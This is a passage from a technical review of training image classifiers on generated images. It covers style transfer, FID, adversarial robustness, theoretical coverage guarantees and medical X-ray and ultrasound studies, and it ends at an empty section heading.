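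$$\text{AdaIN}(c, s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c - \mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel. A decoder turns the result back into a picture, which has roughly the old layout and the painting's textures. The program picks from 1,000 paintings during training, so the same image can appear in a different style each time.

The mixing ratio is the share of generated images in each batch, and two stylisation ratios set how often style transfer is applied to generated images and to photographs. With style transfer, the best mixing ratio was about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on TinyImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. The best mixing ratio was lower with other strong augmentations (random changes to the training images). Stylising generated images more often than photographs generally worked better, which is consistent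 with the idea that generated images have worse textures. More frequent stylisation favoured robustness over clean accuracy.

The mixing ratio that Siedel and colleagues chose as best is probably somewhat too high. They chose it using photographs held out from the classifier's training set, but the generator had been trained on those photographs, so its images resembled them more closely than they would resemble new photographs.

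The full method also includes TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen simple change, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness, to each image. The table shows what each part contributes. TinyImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C are the corrupted versions of the test sets:

| Added to the photographs | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.95% | 24.61% | 77.43% | 48.84% |
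| Generated images | 73.37% | 33.74% | 80.26% | 51.96% |
| Style transfer | 64.21% | 34.82% | 78.94% | 62.27% |
| TrivialAugment | 67.99% | 39.4% | 81.85% | 65.87% |
| Generated images, style transfer | 73.09% | 39.23% | 81.25% | 63.69% |
| Generated images, TrivialAugment | 73.72% | 45.57% | 82.27% | 67.1% |
| Style transfer, TrivialAugment | 68.1% | 44.41% | 82.09% | 70.1% |
| All three | 73.07% | 48.0% | 82.4% | 71.56% |

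Combining generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment nearly doubled accuracy on TinyImageNet-C, from 24.61% to 48.0%. Style transfer and TrivialAugment alone reached 44.41%, so most of that gain is possible without generated images. On CIFAR-100-C, adding generated images to the other two methods raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

With style transfer and TrivialAugment, the network's accuracy on TinyImageNet-C was 65% of its clean accuracy when trained without generated images and 66% when trained with them. The generated images mostly improved accuracy in general, while style transfer and TrivialAugment made the network less sensitive to corruption.

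Siedel and colleagues also trained networks on generated TinyImageNet images alone. When they applied style transfer to enough of the images, the synthetic-only model nearly matched the real-data baseline on clean photographs and outperformed it on corrupted ones. They plot these results without giving exact numbers.

The comparison favors the synthetic-only model because the baseline was trained on photographs without style transfer. Style transfer on photographs alone raised accuracy on TinyImageNet-C by ten points, so a baseline trained that way would be much harder to beat. Still, a synthetic-only model need not be less robust than an ordinary model trained on photographs.

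Style transfer may help for a different reason than the one the researchers give. In edge-map experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, varied styles made networks more robust, but greater reliance on shape did not. Style transfer could be making up for a lack of variety in generated images as well as for wrong textures.

### Why a worse realism score went with better training data

Wang and colleagues concluded that a low Fréchet inception distance (FID) leads to high clean and robust accuracy. They based this mainly on stopping the same generator after different numbers of steps. After five steps, the images had an FID of 35.5 and gave 57.78% accuracy under attack. After 20 steps, the FID was 1.8 and the accuracy under attack was 63.35%.

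The rule fails when images differ in other ways. Networks trained only on generated TinyImageNet images were most accurate when 80% of the images were repainted and most robust when all were. Repainting raised the FID from 17.7 to 28.9 at 80% and to 39.1 at 100%.

The way FID works explains the contradiction. It reduces each set of images to the mean μ and covariance C of its features in a pretrained network, and it grows with

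$$\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\bigl(C + C' - 2\,(C\,C')^{1/2}\bigr)$$

where the primes mark the generated set. Style transfer deliberately replaces the means and spreads of very similar features. Heavy repainting therefore has to worsen the score, even if every object keeps its shape and its correct label. FID registers both defects and deliberate changes of texture, but only the defects make the images worse for training.

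FID can also miss differences that matter. Gowal and colleagues added a million images from each of five sources to the CIFAR-10 photographs, using the best mixing ratio for each:

| Source | FID | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | – | 54.44% |
| Blurry random images | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
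| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM but gave lower accuracy. Its images covered slightly less of the test set. They were also a little more likely to lie closest to a training photograph than to a test photograph, which suggests that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised the training set. The blurry images came from a Gaussian fitted to the pixels of each class. They look nothing like photographs, but they were almost as useful as BigGAN's images when at least half of each batch was real.

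Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help adversarial training. They counted how many independent directions in feature space a classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Training with generated images lowered this number from 14 to 11, perhaps because they are easier to classify than photographs, which would push the network towards simpler features.

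### Is the fragility in the images or in the training?

The training method matters most for robustness to adversarial attacks. The benchmark's ResNet50, trained on photographs with standard training, fell to 17% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 1/255. A network trained adversarially on only generated CIFAR-10 images kept 58% accuracy at 8/255. The two tests use different datasets, but the difference is large enough to show that training on generated images does not prevent a classifier from becoming robust.

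This does not explain why ordinary training on generated images produces more fragile models than ordinary training on photographs. The successful CIFAR-10 generators were trained on the same dataset the classifier would be tested on, and their images are only 32 pixels wide. Both conditions limit the wrong content, unusual styles and missing variety that separate Stable Diffusion's images from ImageNet photographs.

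The generator's training data makes a large difference. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training without generated images gave 21.56% accuracy under attack. Adding images from a generator that Wang and colleagues had trained only on TinyImageNet's 100,000 photographs raised this to 23.40%, while adding images from one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Most of the benefit thus came indirectly from additional photographs. The TinyImageNet results with style transfer have the same limitation, because those generated images also came from a generator trained on ImageNet.

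There is less evidence at full ImageNet size. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images to the photographs used to train a ResNet-152, which raised its accuracy under attack by less than one point. A ResNet-50 gained almost nothing. The gains of three to five points in 2026 are more encouraging, but those networks started from weights pretrained on photographs. None of these studies adversarially trained an ImageNet classifier on text-to-image pictures alone. Adversarially training one classifier on photographs and another on the same number of Stable Diffusion images, with the same settings, would show how much of the gap is due to the images.

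The compute required may be one reason nobody has done this. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. At the speeds Wang and colleagues report, their largest CIFAR-10 network needed about two weeks on eight A100 GPUs, and generating its 50 million images took another four or five days on four A100s.

Style transfer is faster than adversarial training, taking about 2.6 times as long as ordinary training. It also suits a developer who has no photographs of the target classes, because it needs only paintings and an encoder pretrained on photographs, so all the classifier's training images can still come from a generator.

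## Theory: when synthetic training carries over to real images

The experiments so far don't show whether their results would hold for another generator or another set of classes. In several theoretical papers, researchers look for conditions under which success on generated images guarantees success on real ones. In the most direct of these papers, from October 2026, Odunlami and colleagues show that success on real images depends heavily on whether the generator can produce every kind of image in the real data.

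### Full, partial and no coverage

They consider a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1. P is the distribution of real images and Q the distribution of generated ones. Both share one labelling rule: the probability η(x) that image x belongs to class 1 does not depend on where x came from. The generator may therefore produce the wrong mixture of images, but never the wrong labels. There are three possible cases:

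- The generator covers all real images. Any set of images with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P, or P ≪ Q in symbols.
- The generator covers some real images. P then splits into two parts, P = Pᵃ + Pˢ, where Pᵃ ≪ Q and Pˢ lies entirely in a region that the generator never reaches.
- The generator covers no real images. Some region contains all the real images and none of the generated ones, or P ⊥ Q.

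A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong in each case. Each "image" is a point between 0 and 1, and it belongs to class 1 if it is above 0.5. Real and generated images are each spread evenly over their ranges in the table. The last row uses 1,000 equal strips of the line, numbered from the left.

| Coverage | Real images | Generated images | Classifier | Error, generated | Error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
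| All | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | Puts the boundary at 0.55 | 5% | 10% |
| Some | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.8 | Right up to 0.8, wrong above it | 0% | 20% |
| None | Even-numbered strips | Odd-numbered strips | Right on odd strips, wrong on even ones | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, real images are twice as dense as generated ones wherever real images occur, so the error rate on real images can be at most twice the rate on generated ones. In the other two rows, testing on generated images cannot detect the errors on real ones.

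### When the generator covers everything

The density ratio dP/dQ is how many times more common an image is among real images than among generated ones. Suppose it never exceeds some constant C. Let ŷₙ be a classifier trained on n generated images and y* the best possible classifier. Odunlami and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{err}_P(\hat{y}_n) - \text{err}_P(y^*) \lesssim \sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

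Here ε measures how far the best network of the chosen type is from the true label probabilities, c depends mainly on how flexible that type of network is, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Training on real images gives a bound of the same form. For both real and synthetic images, if ε is zero, training on 16 times as many images halves the bound.

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the true label probabilities and the network's predictions. Training on generated images makes its average over Q small. The average over real images is the same quantity weighted by the density ratio:

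$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{KL}] = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\text{KL}\cdot\frac{dP}{dQ}\right] \leq C\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{KL}]$$

A standard inequality then limits the excess error to the square root of twice this average, so moving to real images multiplies the bound by at most √C. A weaker version of the theorem allows an unbounded ratio if an average of its powers is finite, but learning may then be slower. If only the average of the squared ratio is finite, halving the bound takes 256 times as many images instead of 16.

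This proof also limits the error in the predicted probabilities, not only in the labels. With full coverage and a modest C, a classifier with accurate probabilities on generated images therefore cannot be badly calibrated on real ones, though the paper does not include this conclusion.

Nobody can check the coverage condition for real images, and it probably fails for many generators. GANs and variational autoencoders turn a short list of numbers into a much longer list of pixel values, so their outputs most likely fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images. A diffusion model that works directly on pixels may avoid this problem, but Stable Diffusion probably does not, because its decoder expands a small grid into a full image. Even where coverage holds, some real images may be so rare among generated ones that C is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

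### When real images lie outside the generator's reach

Without coverage, the guarantee disappears. If the generator covers no real images and the network type is flexible enough, then for any small ε > 0 there is a network ŷ with

$$\text{err}_Q(\hat{y}) \leq \text{err}_Q(y^*) + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \text{err}_P(\hat{y}) \geq 1 - \text{err}_P(y^*) - \varepsilon$$

This network gives the same answer as the best classifier wherever the generator produces images and the opposite answer everywhere else. It is therefore nearly perfect on generated images and nearly as wrong as possible on real ones. If the generator covers some of the real images, the network is nearly as wrong as possible on the rest. A larger generated training or test set cannot expose the problem, because it never includes images from the region where the network is wrong.

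A classifier trained on generated images can also fail on real ones when the two distributions are close together. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one has to move the generated images to turn their distribution into the real one. In the example with 1,000 strips, every generated image has to move one strip to the right, so the distance is 0.001. With a million strips, the distance falls to a millionth, but the classifier that alternates between strips still has 0% error on generated images and 100% error on real ones. The Fréchet inception distance is a Wasserstein distance between simplified summaries of the two image sets, so a good score cannot guarantee a good classifier.

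### Limiting how fast the answer can change

The classifier in the last row must change its answer about a thousand times between 0 and 1. Limiting how quickly its output can change rules this out. Let f(x) be the network's score for image x, positive for class 1 and negative for class 0, and let f*(x) be the true log-odds, log(η/(1−η)). Suppose both functions are Lipschitz, so that moving an image by a distance d changes f by at most L_f·d and f* by at most L*·d. The theorem also assumes that neither label is ever completely certain.

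Each generated image x that the network classifies in agreement with the best classifier then vouches for a ball around it, with radius

$$r(x) = \min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\; \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

Inside the ball, neither score can cross zero, so both the network's answer and the best answer stay the same. If U is the union of all these balls, Odunlami and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err}_P(\hat{y}) - \text{err}_P(y^*) \leq P(X \notin U)$$

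The excess error is at most the share of real images outside every ball. In the example with strips, let the true log-odds be f*(x) = 10(x − 0.5) and the network's score be f(x) = 10(x − 0.52). A generated image at 0.7 has a radius of 0.18, so its ball runs from 0.52 to 0.88. Together, the balls cover the whole line except from 0.50 to 0.52. The network's error on real images is therefore at most two percentage points above the best possible, even though the generator covers none of those images.

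For ordinary deep networks, the balls are probably tiny. A ball cannot include an image that the network classifies differently. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it a distance of about 1.5. Attacks of this size made the benchmark's synthetic-only models misclassify almost all photographs. If the networks are equally fragile on generated images, almost all the balls have a radius of at most about 1.5. Two pictures whose values typically differ by 0.1 are about 39 apart, so hardly any photograph would lie inside a ball. Adversarial training enlarges the balls, which may be one reason its benefits carry over to photographs.

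A second version of the theorem replaces the balls with the Wasserstein distance W and a constant L that combines the speed limits:

$$\text{err}_P(\hat{y}_n) - \text{err}_P(y^*) \lesssim \sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} + L\,W(P,Q)}$$

A stricter limit on the network lowers L but raises ε, because a network whose output can change only slowly with its input may not be able to represent the true rule. An intermediate limit may therefore work best.

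### Tests on points and on pictures

Odunlami and colleagues first tested the theory on points in a plane. When the real points formed a ring inside a disc of generated points, training on real or generated points reduced the error at a similar rate. With few generated points, results varied more between runs because sometimes hardly any of them fell in the ring.

They then gradually moved the generated disc away from the real one. When they moved it across the class boundary, the training set lost one class, and the error soon jumped to the level of guessing. When they moved it along the boundary, the training set kept both classes, and the typical network still did much better than guessing after the discs had stopped overlapping. The location of the missing images can therefore matter more than their number.

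The image test used all 10,400 photographs from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and four image generators recreated photographs from the captions. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, and HunyuanImage 3.0 made 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200 generated images.

A detector built on V-JEPA, a large pretrained vision network, told the real and generated pictures apart almost perfectly. A perfect detector exists exactly when P ⊥ Q, meaning that some region contains all the real images and none of the generated ones. An almost perfect score on a finite set of pictures does not prove that there is no overlap, but it makes full coverage by these generators unlikely.

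Next, they built the bad classifier from the theorem, discussed under calibration, which has at most 0.5% error on generated images and 99.25% error on real ones. They trained a network on generated images with correct labels and on photographs with reversed labels. Their success is further evidence of separation, because if many real and generated images overlapped, their labels would contradict each other and no network could fit both sets.

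Finally, they trained 90 networks from 14 families in the ordinary way, using only generated images. For each generator, the networks' error rates on generated test images correlated with their error rates on photographs, most strongly for Qwen-Image (r² = 0.92).

### Why ordinary training avoids the worst case

To fail as badly as the deliberately built classifier, a network has to learn to recognise both the animal and whether the picture is real, then reverse its answer about the animal whenever the picture is real. The reversed labels rewarded this behaviour. Training on generated images alone does not, because every training picture is generated, so the distinction between real and generated doesn't help predict the label. A simpler rule that treats a real bear like a generated one fits the training data just as well.

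Odunlami and colleagues attribute the good behaviour to inductive biases, the preferences built into a network's architecture and training procedure, but leave open why these help so much. The training loss cannot explain the good behaviour, because both rules achieve the same loss. These biases can fail when a shortcut works on the training data, as probably happened in the frog experiment by Paxton and colleagues.

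A network can also avoid the worst case and still recognise few photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained a network on Qwen-Image pictures in the ordinary way, and it recognised nearly all new pictures from that generator but only a tenth of photographs. Their task had more classes and their pictures were less varied, but the result shows that the correlation among the 90 networks is useful mainly for comparing architectures trained on the same images. It can't be used to predict how accurate any of them will be on photographs, or to choose a generator.

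### When adversarial robustness transfers

Distance is a better guide when the quantity of interest is itself a distance. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an image to the nearest point with a wrong answer:

$$\text{Rob}(h, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Bigl[\inf_{h(x') \neq y} d(x, x')\Bigr]$$

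An image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as zero. If real and generated images have the same class proportions, then for every classifier

$$|\text{Rob}(h, Q) - \text{Rob}(h, P)| \leq W_c(P, Q)$$

where W_c is the Wasserstein distance computed within each class and averaged over the classes.

The proof pairs each real image with a generated image of the same class. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the real image to its nearest error is at most the distance to its generated partner plus the partner's distance to its own nearest error. The same argument holds with the two images swapped, so their distances to error differ by at most the distance between them. Averaging over the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the bound.

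This is consistent with the negative result of Odunlami and colleagues. An error rate can jump from 0 to 1 over a tiny distance, but the distance to the nearest error changes gradually for any classifier. In the example with 1,000 strips, the alternating classifier has perfect accuracy on generated images, but its average robustness there is only about 0.00025 because misclassified points are always nearby. Its robustness on real images is zero, and the difference between the two values is well below the Wasserstein distance of 0.001. A classifier with a much larger average robustness on generated images could not have misclassified every real image.

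For real pictures, W_c is too hard to compute, so Sehwag and colleagues use a substitute. They train a detector to tell real from generated images while an attacker makes small changes to both, and repeat this with larger and larger changes. The sooner the detector fails, the closer the two sets are. Their score, ARC, is the area between the curve of the detector's accuracy and the 50% line. To test it, they trained networks only on a million generated CIFAR-10 images from each of seven generators. All of them except DDPM are GANs:

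| Generator | Accuracy of an ordinary detector | ARC | Accuracy on photographs, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 98.3% | 0.06 | 94.8% | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 99.9% | 0.32 | 91.2% | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 99.9% | 1.09 | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 99.9% | 1.19 | 92.7% | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 99.6% | 1.30 | 87.4% | 33.7% |
| NDA | 99.9% | 1.43 | 84.9% | 33.4% |
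| DiffBigGAN | 99.9% | 1.55 | 86.7% | 32.4% |

ARC ranks the seven generators in exactly the same order as the robustness of classifiers trained on their images. An ordinary detector can't provide this ranking because it recognises images from all seven. It separates even DDPM images from photographs 98.3% of the time, yet a network trained only on DDPM images classifies 94.8% of photographs correctly. Easy detection is therefore weak evidence that images will make bad training data. The differences that the detector finds between DDPM images and photographs are apparently so faint that small changes to the pixels hide them.

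ARC does not guarantee robustness, though. The paper proves that W_c is at least four times ARC, but a guarantee would require an upper bound on W_c. The researchers checked the main bound only on artificial data with a known distribution.

### The best share of generated images in theory

*Beyond Real Data* analyses what happens when a developer has N photographs and an unlimited supply of generated images. The network minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

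$$(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(h, x_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\bigl[\ell(h, x)\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the loss of network h on an image and λ is the weight of the generated images. They act as a regulariser, a penalty that stops the network from fitting a few photographs too closely. The analysis rests on algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if replacing one photograph changes the trained network's loss on any image only slightly, and a stable method cannot overfit much. In simplified form, the expected loss on real images satisfies

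$$\text{loss} \lesssim R^* + \lambda\,\xi\,W(P,Q) + (1-\lambda)\,K\,\Delta^{2/(d+2)}$$

R* is the lowest loss that any allowed network can reach, and ξ and K are constants. The second term is the error from training on the wrong distribution, which grows with λ. The third is the error from having few photographs, which shrinks as λ grows, partly because Δ contains terms divided by λ. The sum of these two terms is a U-shaped curve with the best λ at the bottom. The best λ is larger when the generated images are closer to real ones, and it is 1 when the distance between them is zero. The theorem requires this distance to be small and the networks to be Lipschitz, which excludes classifiers like the one that alternates between strips.

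The d in the exponent is roughly the number of independent ways real images vary, and it makes the third term shrink very slowly. If d were 40, reducing Δ by a factor of 1,000 would lower the term by only 28%.

The paper analyses a simpler method, kernel regression, in more detail. For this method, the best number of generated examples grows roughly as N to the power of three-quarters, where N is the number of real examples. With 16 times as many real examples, the best number of generated ones is only about 8 times as large, so they make up a smaller share of the training data.

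The CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, with 500 photographs, agrees with the prediction about distance. Accuracy kept rising with more of the best generated images, while the benefit of the worse ones levelled off or reversed. The experiment does not test the formula for the best ratio. The generator had learned from 50,000 other photographs, which may account for much of the gain.

The formula is hard to use. For one set of images, it gave a best ratio of 1.958 generated images per real one, close to the observed value of 2, but only 0.12 after the researchers rescaled the same data to unit variance. In the mixing experiments described earlier, no single ratio worked across tasks either.

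### Wrong labels

The guarantees of Odunlami and colleagues assume that a generated image's label is as reliable as a real one's. The labels on the "papillon" butterflies and the aircraft with the wrong engines are not. Full coverage does not fix such errors. If a generator mislabels every point between 0.50 and 0.52 as class 0, a network trained on unlimited data will learn a boundary at 0.52.

In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) isolate this problem by giving real and synthetic examples the same inputs but different labelling rules. If a share p of the training data is synthetic and the two kinds are shuffled together, the excess error levels off as the training set grows, at about p² times the average squared difference between the two rules, rather than falling to zero. This floor is 1% of the average squared difference at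 p = 10% and 25% at p = 50%.

Training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards removes the error floor, because the second stage gradually corrects the wrong rule learned in the first. This may help explain why sequential training usually beat simple mixing in the experiments by Wachter and colleagues. The first stage is still useful if it gives the model a better starting point. A model trained only on synthetic data has no second stage, so the whole error remains.

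Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, had already found the same kind of floor for other regression methods. They warn that a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even if only 1% of the data is synthetic. But by the p² rule, the floor at 1% is only a ten-thousandth of the squared difference, which may be too small to notice. Both papers analyse linear models, so the exact numbers may not apply to deep image classifiers.

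### Shape, confidence and damaged photographs

None of these theorems predicts shape bias. They deal with error rates, losses and distances, and two classifiers can match on all three even if one relies on shape and the other on texture. The only result on calibration is the indirect one, which assumes full coverage. The synthetic ViT-B's poor calibration on ImageNet photographs is consistent with incomplete coverage, but also with the network already being overconfident on generated images.

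The theory applies to common corruptions if P is the distribution of damaged photographs. A generator that produces only clean pictures does not cover damaged ones, so a synthetic-only model has no guarantee of accuracy on them. But clean photographs do not cover heavily damaged ones either, and real-data models still lose less accuracy. Coverage alone cannot explain that difference, because it does not determine how a network behaves on images unlike any in its training set.

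## Applied studies: medical and laboratory images

Generated training images are more attractive in medicine and laboratory work than on ImageNet because real images are harder to collect and label. Medical images are often private and need an expert to label them, and some events, such as a laboratory robot's mistakes, are too rare to photograph often. Chest X-rays all show the same body part from nearly the same angle, so a generator that repeats one composition may do less harm than it would on ImageNet, but a wrong detail may do more because it can change the diagnosis.

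The studies below use either general-purpose generators, trained on broad collections of images and text, or generators trained further on hospital images. A classifier trained on a hospital-trained generator's output draws indirectly on images of thousands of real patients, even if it never trains on those images. Most of the medical classifiers also started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs. In this section, "synthetic-only" therefore means trained without real images of the task itself.

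### A general-purpose generator tested on real patients

For *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, researchers used Nano Banana, Google's image generator and editor. They generated 300 images for each of three diagnoses, half of them showing the disease, and used 220 of each set to fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet. They then tested the networks on real patients. AUROC here measures how well a model ranks images with the disease above those without it:

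| Diagnosis and test set | Real test images | AUROC, generated training images | AUROC, real training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray dataset | 5,856 | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia, RSNA dataset | 14,863 | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Kidney stones, CT | 4,122 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public set | 1,149 | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private set | 141 | 0.663 | 0.628 |

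In the first three rows, the comparison is with the same network trained on an equal number of real images. In the last two, it is with VisionFM, a large model pretrained on eye images and fine-tuned on real ones.

All three matched comparisons favour real images, by 0.03 to 0.05, but the researchers call the results comparable because none of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The uncertainty is large. For kidney stones, the 95% interval runs from 0.600 to 0.823 with generated images and from 0.602 to 0.897 with real ones. The researchers say they did not design the experiments to show that generated images are as good as real ones. The results are good evidence for the narrower claim that a few hundred generated images can be nearly as useful as a few hundred real ones for adapting a pretrained network.

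As on ImageNet, scores on generated test images were far too optimistic. The pneumonia classifier reached an AUROC of 0.994 on generated X-rays.

Some of the generator's faults were easy to remove by cropping. Its X-rays carried a watermark and often showed more of the body than a chest X-ray should. Cropping them raised AUROC on the Chest X-Ray dataset from 0.643 to 0.792 but made little difference on the RSNA dataset.

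The retinal classifier did much worse on the private test set than on the public one. The private images are probably harder, since VisionFM's score fell by about as much. Another possible but less likely explanation is that Nano Banana was trained on some of the public test images.

The researchers also trained a pneumonia classifier on 300 images from RoentGen-v2, a generator fine-tuned on chest X-rays. This classifier did about as well as the Nano Banana classifier on the Chest X-Ray dataset and better on RSNA. This is the most direct comparison here between a general-purpose generator and a medical one, and it suggests that fine-tuning on chest X-rays gives a modest advantage.

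### Calibration depends on how many patients are ill

The study judges calibration from curves of predicted risk against actual frequency, rather than from a single number such as the ECE. The synthetic-only classifiers were better calibrated than the real-data ones for kidney stones and for pneumonia on the Chest X-Ray dataset. On RSNA, another pneumonia dataset, the real-data classifier was generally better calibrated. On the retinal images, VisionFM was also better calibrated than the synthetic-only classifier over parts of the risk range. Except on kidney stones and Chest X-Ray, the synthetic-only classifiers tended to overestimate risk.

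Part of this overestimation may come from the training sets' equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on such a balanced set and states a risk p. In a population where a share π of patients is ill, the correct risk p′ is given by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

provided that ill and healthy patients look the same in both groups. In the public retinal set, 11% of images show a detachment, so a stated risk of 50% should be 11%. Temperature scaling cannot correct this, because with two classes it leaves a probability of 50% unchanged.

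About 73% of the images in the Chest X-Ray dataset show pneumonia, compared with 40% in RSNA. A classifier that tends to predict high probabilities of pneumonia would therefore appear better calibrated on Chest X-Ray. This fits the results but cannot fully explain them. The real-data pneumonia classifier was also trained on a balanced set, yet it was better calibrated on RSNA. The synthetic-only kidney-stone classifier also did relatively well, although only 21% of its test images showed stones.

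The researchers also asked whether acting on the models' risks would help patients. If a doctor treats everyone whose stated risk is above a threshold t, the net benefit over N patients is

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

In the net benefit calculation, at a threshold of 20%, one unnecessary treatment cancels a quarter of the benefit of a necessary one. On the Chest X-Ray dataset, the synthetic-only classifier had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one at every threshold shown. On RSNA, the real-data classifier was generally better. For kidney stones, neither classifier consistently beat both of those strategies.

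### Adding a few generated ultrasound images

In the same study, the researchers added generated images to 7,132 real ultrasound images of the carotid artery, which a network used to estimate a person's age group. Adding 120 generated images for ages 40 to 44 raised the average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.747. This gain is surprisingly large for less than 2% more images, and the two uncertainty intervals overlap. Replacing 240 real images with generated ones left the average AUROC about the same, at 0.729.

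In the frog experiment by Paxton and colleagues, the shortcut of telling generated images from real ones probably misled the network. That shortcut would have been much less useful here, because most images in every age group were still real.

Adding ultrasound images generated for different body mass indexes (BMI) to the training data slightly reduced the network's error in estimating BMI, but it is less clear what the network learned from them. When an expert tried to pick the image with the higher BMI in each of 50 generated pairs, the expert was right on 18, wrong on 16 and answered "cannot recognize" on 16.

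### Generators trained on chest X-rays

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, introduced RoentGen-v2. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 68,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from one Boston hospital, along with the radiologists' reports. They then generated 565,000 X-rays, balanced them by sex and race, and trained classifiers in four ways. The table shows AUROC averaged over the diagnoses:

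| Test set | 66,000 real | 565,000 generated | Both mixed | Generated first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | – | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

The synthetic-only classifier was slightly worse than the real-data one on images from the original hospital, but better on CheXpert and PadChest and about equal on VinDr. It needed at least 300,000 generated images to match the real-data classifier on these outside datasets, so each generated X-ray was less useful for training than a real one. The synthetic set's balance between patient groups may also have helped, since the real training set had far fewer Asian and Hispanic patients.

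Fine-tuning the generator did not hurt performance on X-rays from another hospital, although it did on sketches in Bansal and Grover's experiments. The reason may be that these X-rays are closer to the training data than sketches are to photographs.

Training on generated images first and real ones afterwards worked best in every case. After this pretraining, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000. The real-data saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because the generator had already been trained on the full collection. The method is mainly useful to a second hospital that can download the generator or its images.

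### Synthetic pretraining and fine-tuning with CompDiff

In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on RoentGen-v2 for rare groups of patients. RoentGen-v2 takes age, sex and race from the prompt, along with the medical findings. CompDiff encodes these three attributes separately and passes them to the denoiser alongside the text, so that it can combine "over 80", "Asian" and "female", for example, even if no training image showed all three.

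Their classifiers trained on 62,000 to 415,000 generated X-rays. The synthetic-only ones started from ImageNet weights, as did the others in this table of AUROC over eight labels:

| Training | MIMIC-CXR, RoentGen-v2 | MIMIC-CXR, CompDiff | CheXpert, RoentGen-v2 | CheXpert, CompDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.736 |
| Generated and real mixed | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.753 |
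| Generated first, then all real | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.781 | 0.784 |

Adding real X-rays helped much more than improving the generator. Fine-tuning on them raised AUROC by about 0.06 at the original hospital and 0.05 on CheXpert, while switching to CompDiff added about 0.01 without real X-rays and almost nothing with them. The order of training made a difference, as it did in Wachter and colleagues' experiments on small photographs.

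Ibrahim and colleagues also varied the share of real X-rays used for fine-tuning from 1% to 100%. On each test set, CompDiff beat Roentgen-v2 in 40 of 48 combinations of share, generated training set and starting weights. It won 23 of the 24 that started from random weights and 17 of the 24 that started from ImageNet weights. These comparisons are between two generators, so they do not show what share of real X-rays is enough. Moroianu and colleagues' figure of fewer than 10,000 real X-rays, about 15% of their real set, is better evidence of how many are enough.

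Neither generator reproduced much of the variety in real X-rays. Coverage was 14% for CompDiff, the better of the two, and 8% for RoentGen-v2. Their guidance scale of 7.5 may be partly responsible, since a high scale greatly reduced variety on ImageNet. The classifiers still learned something useful, so low coverage of individual images does not prevent a network from learning the signs of disease.

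### Patient subgroups

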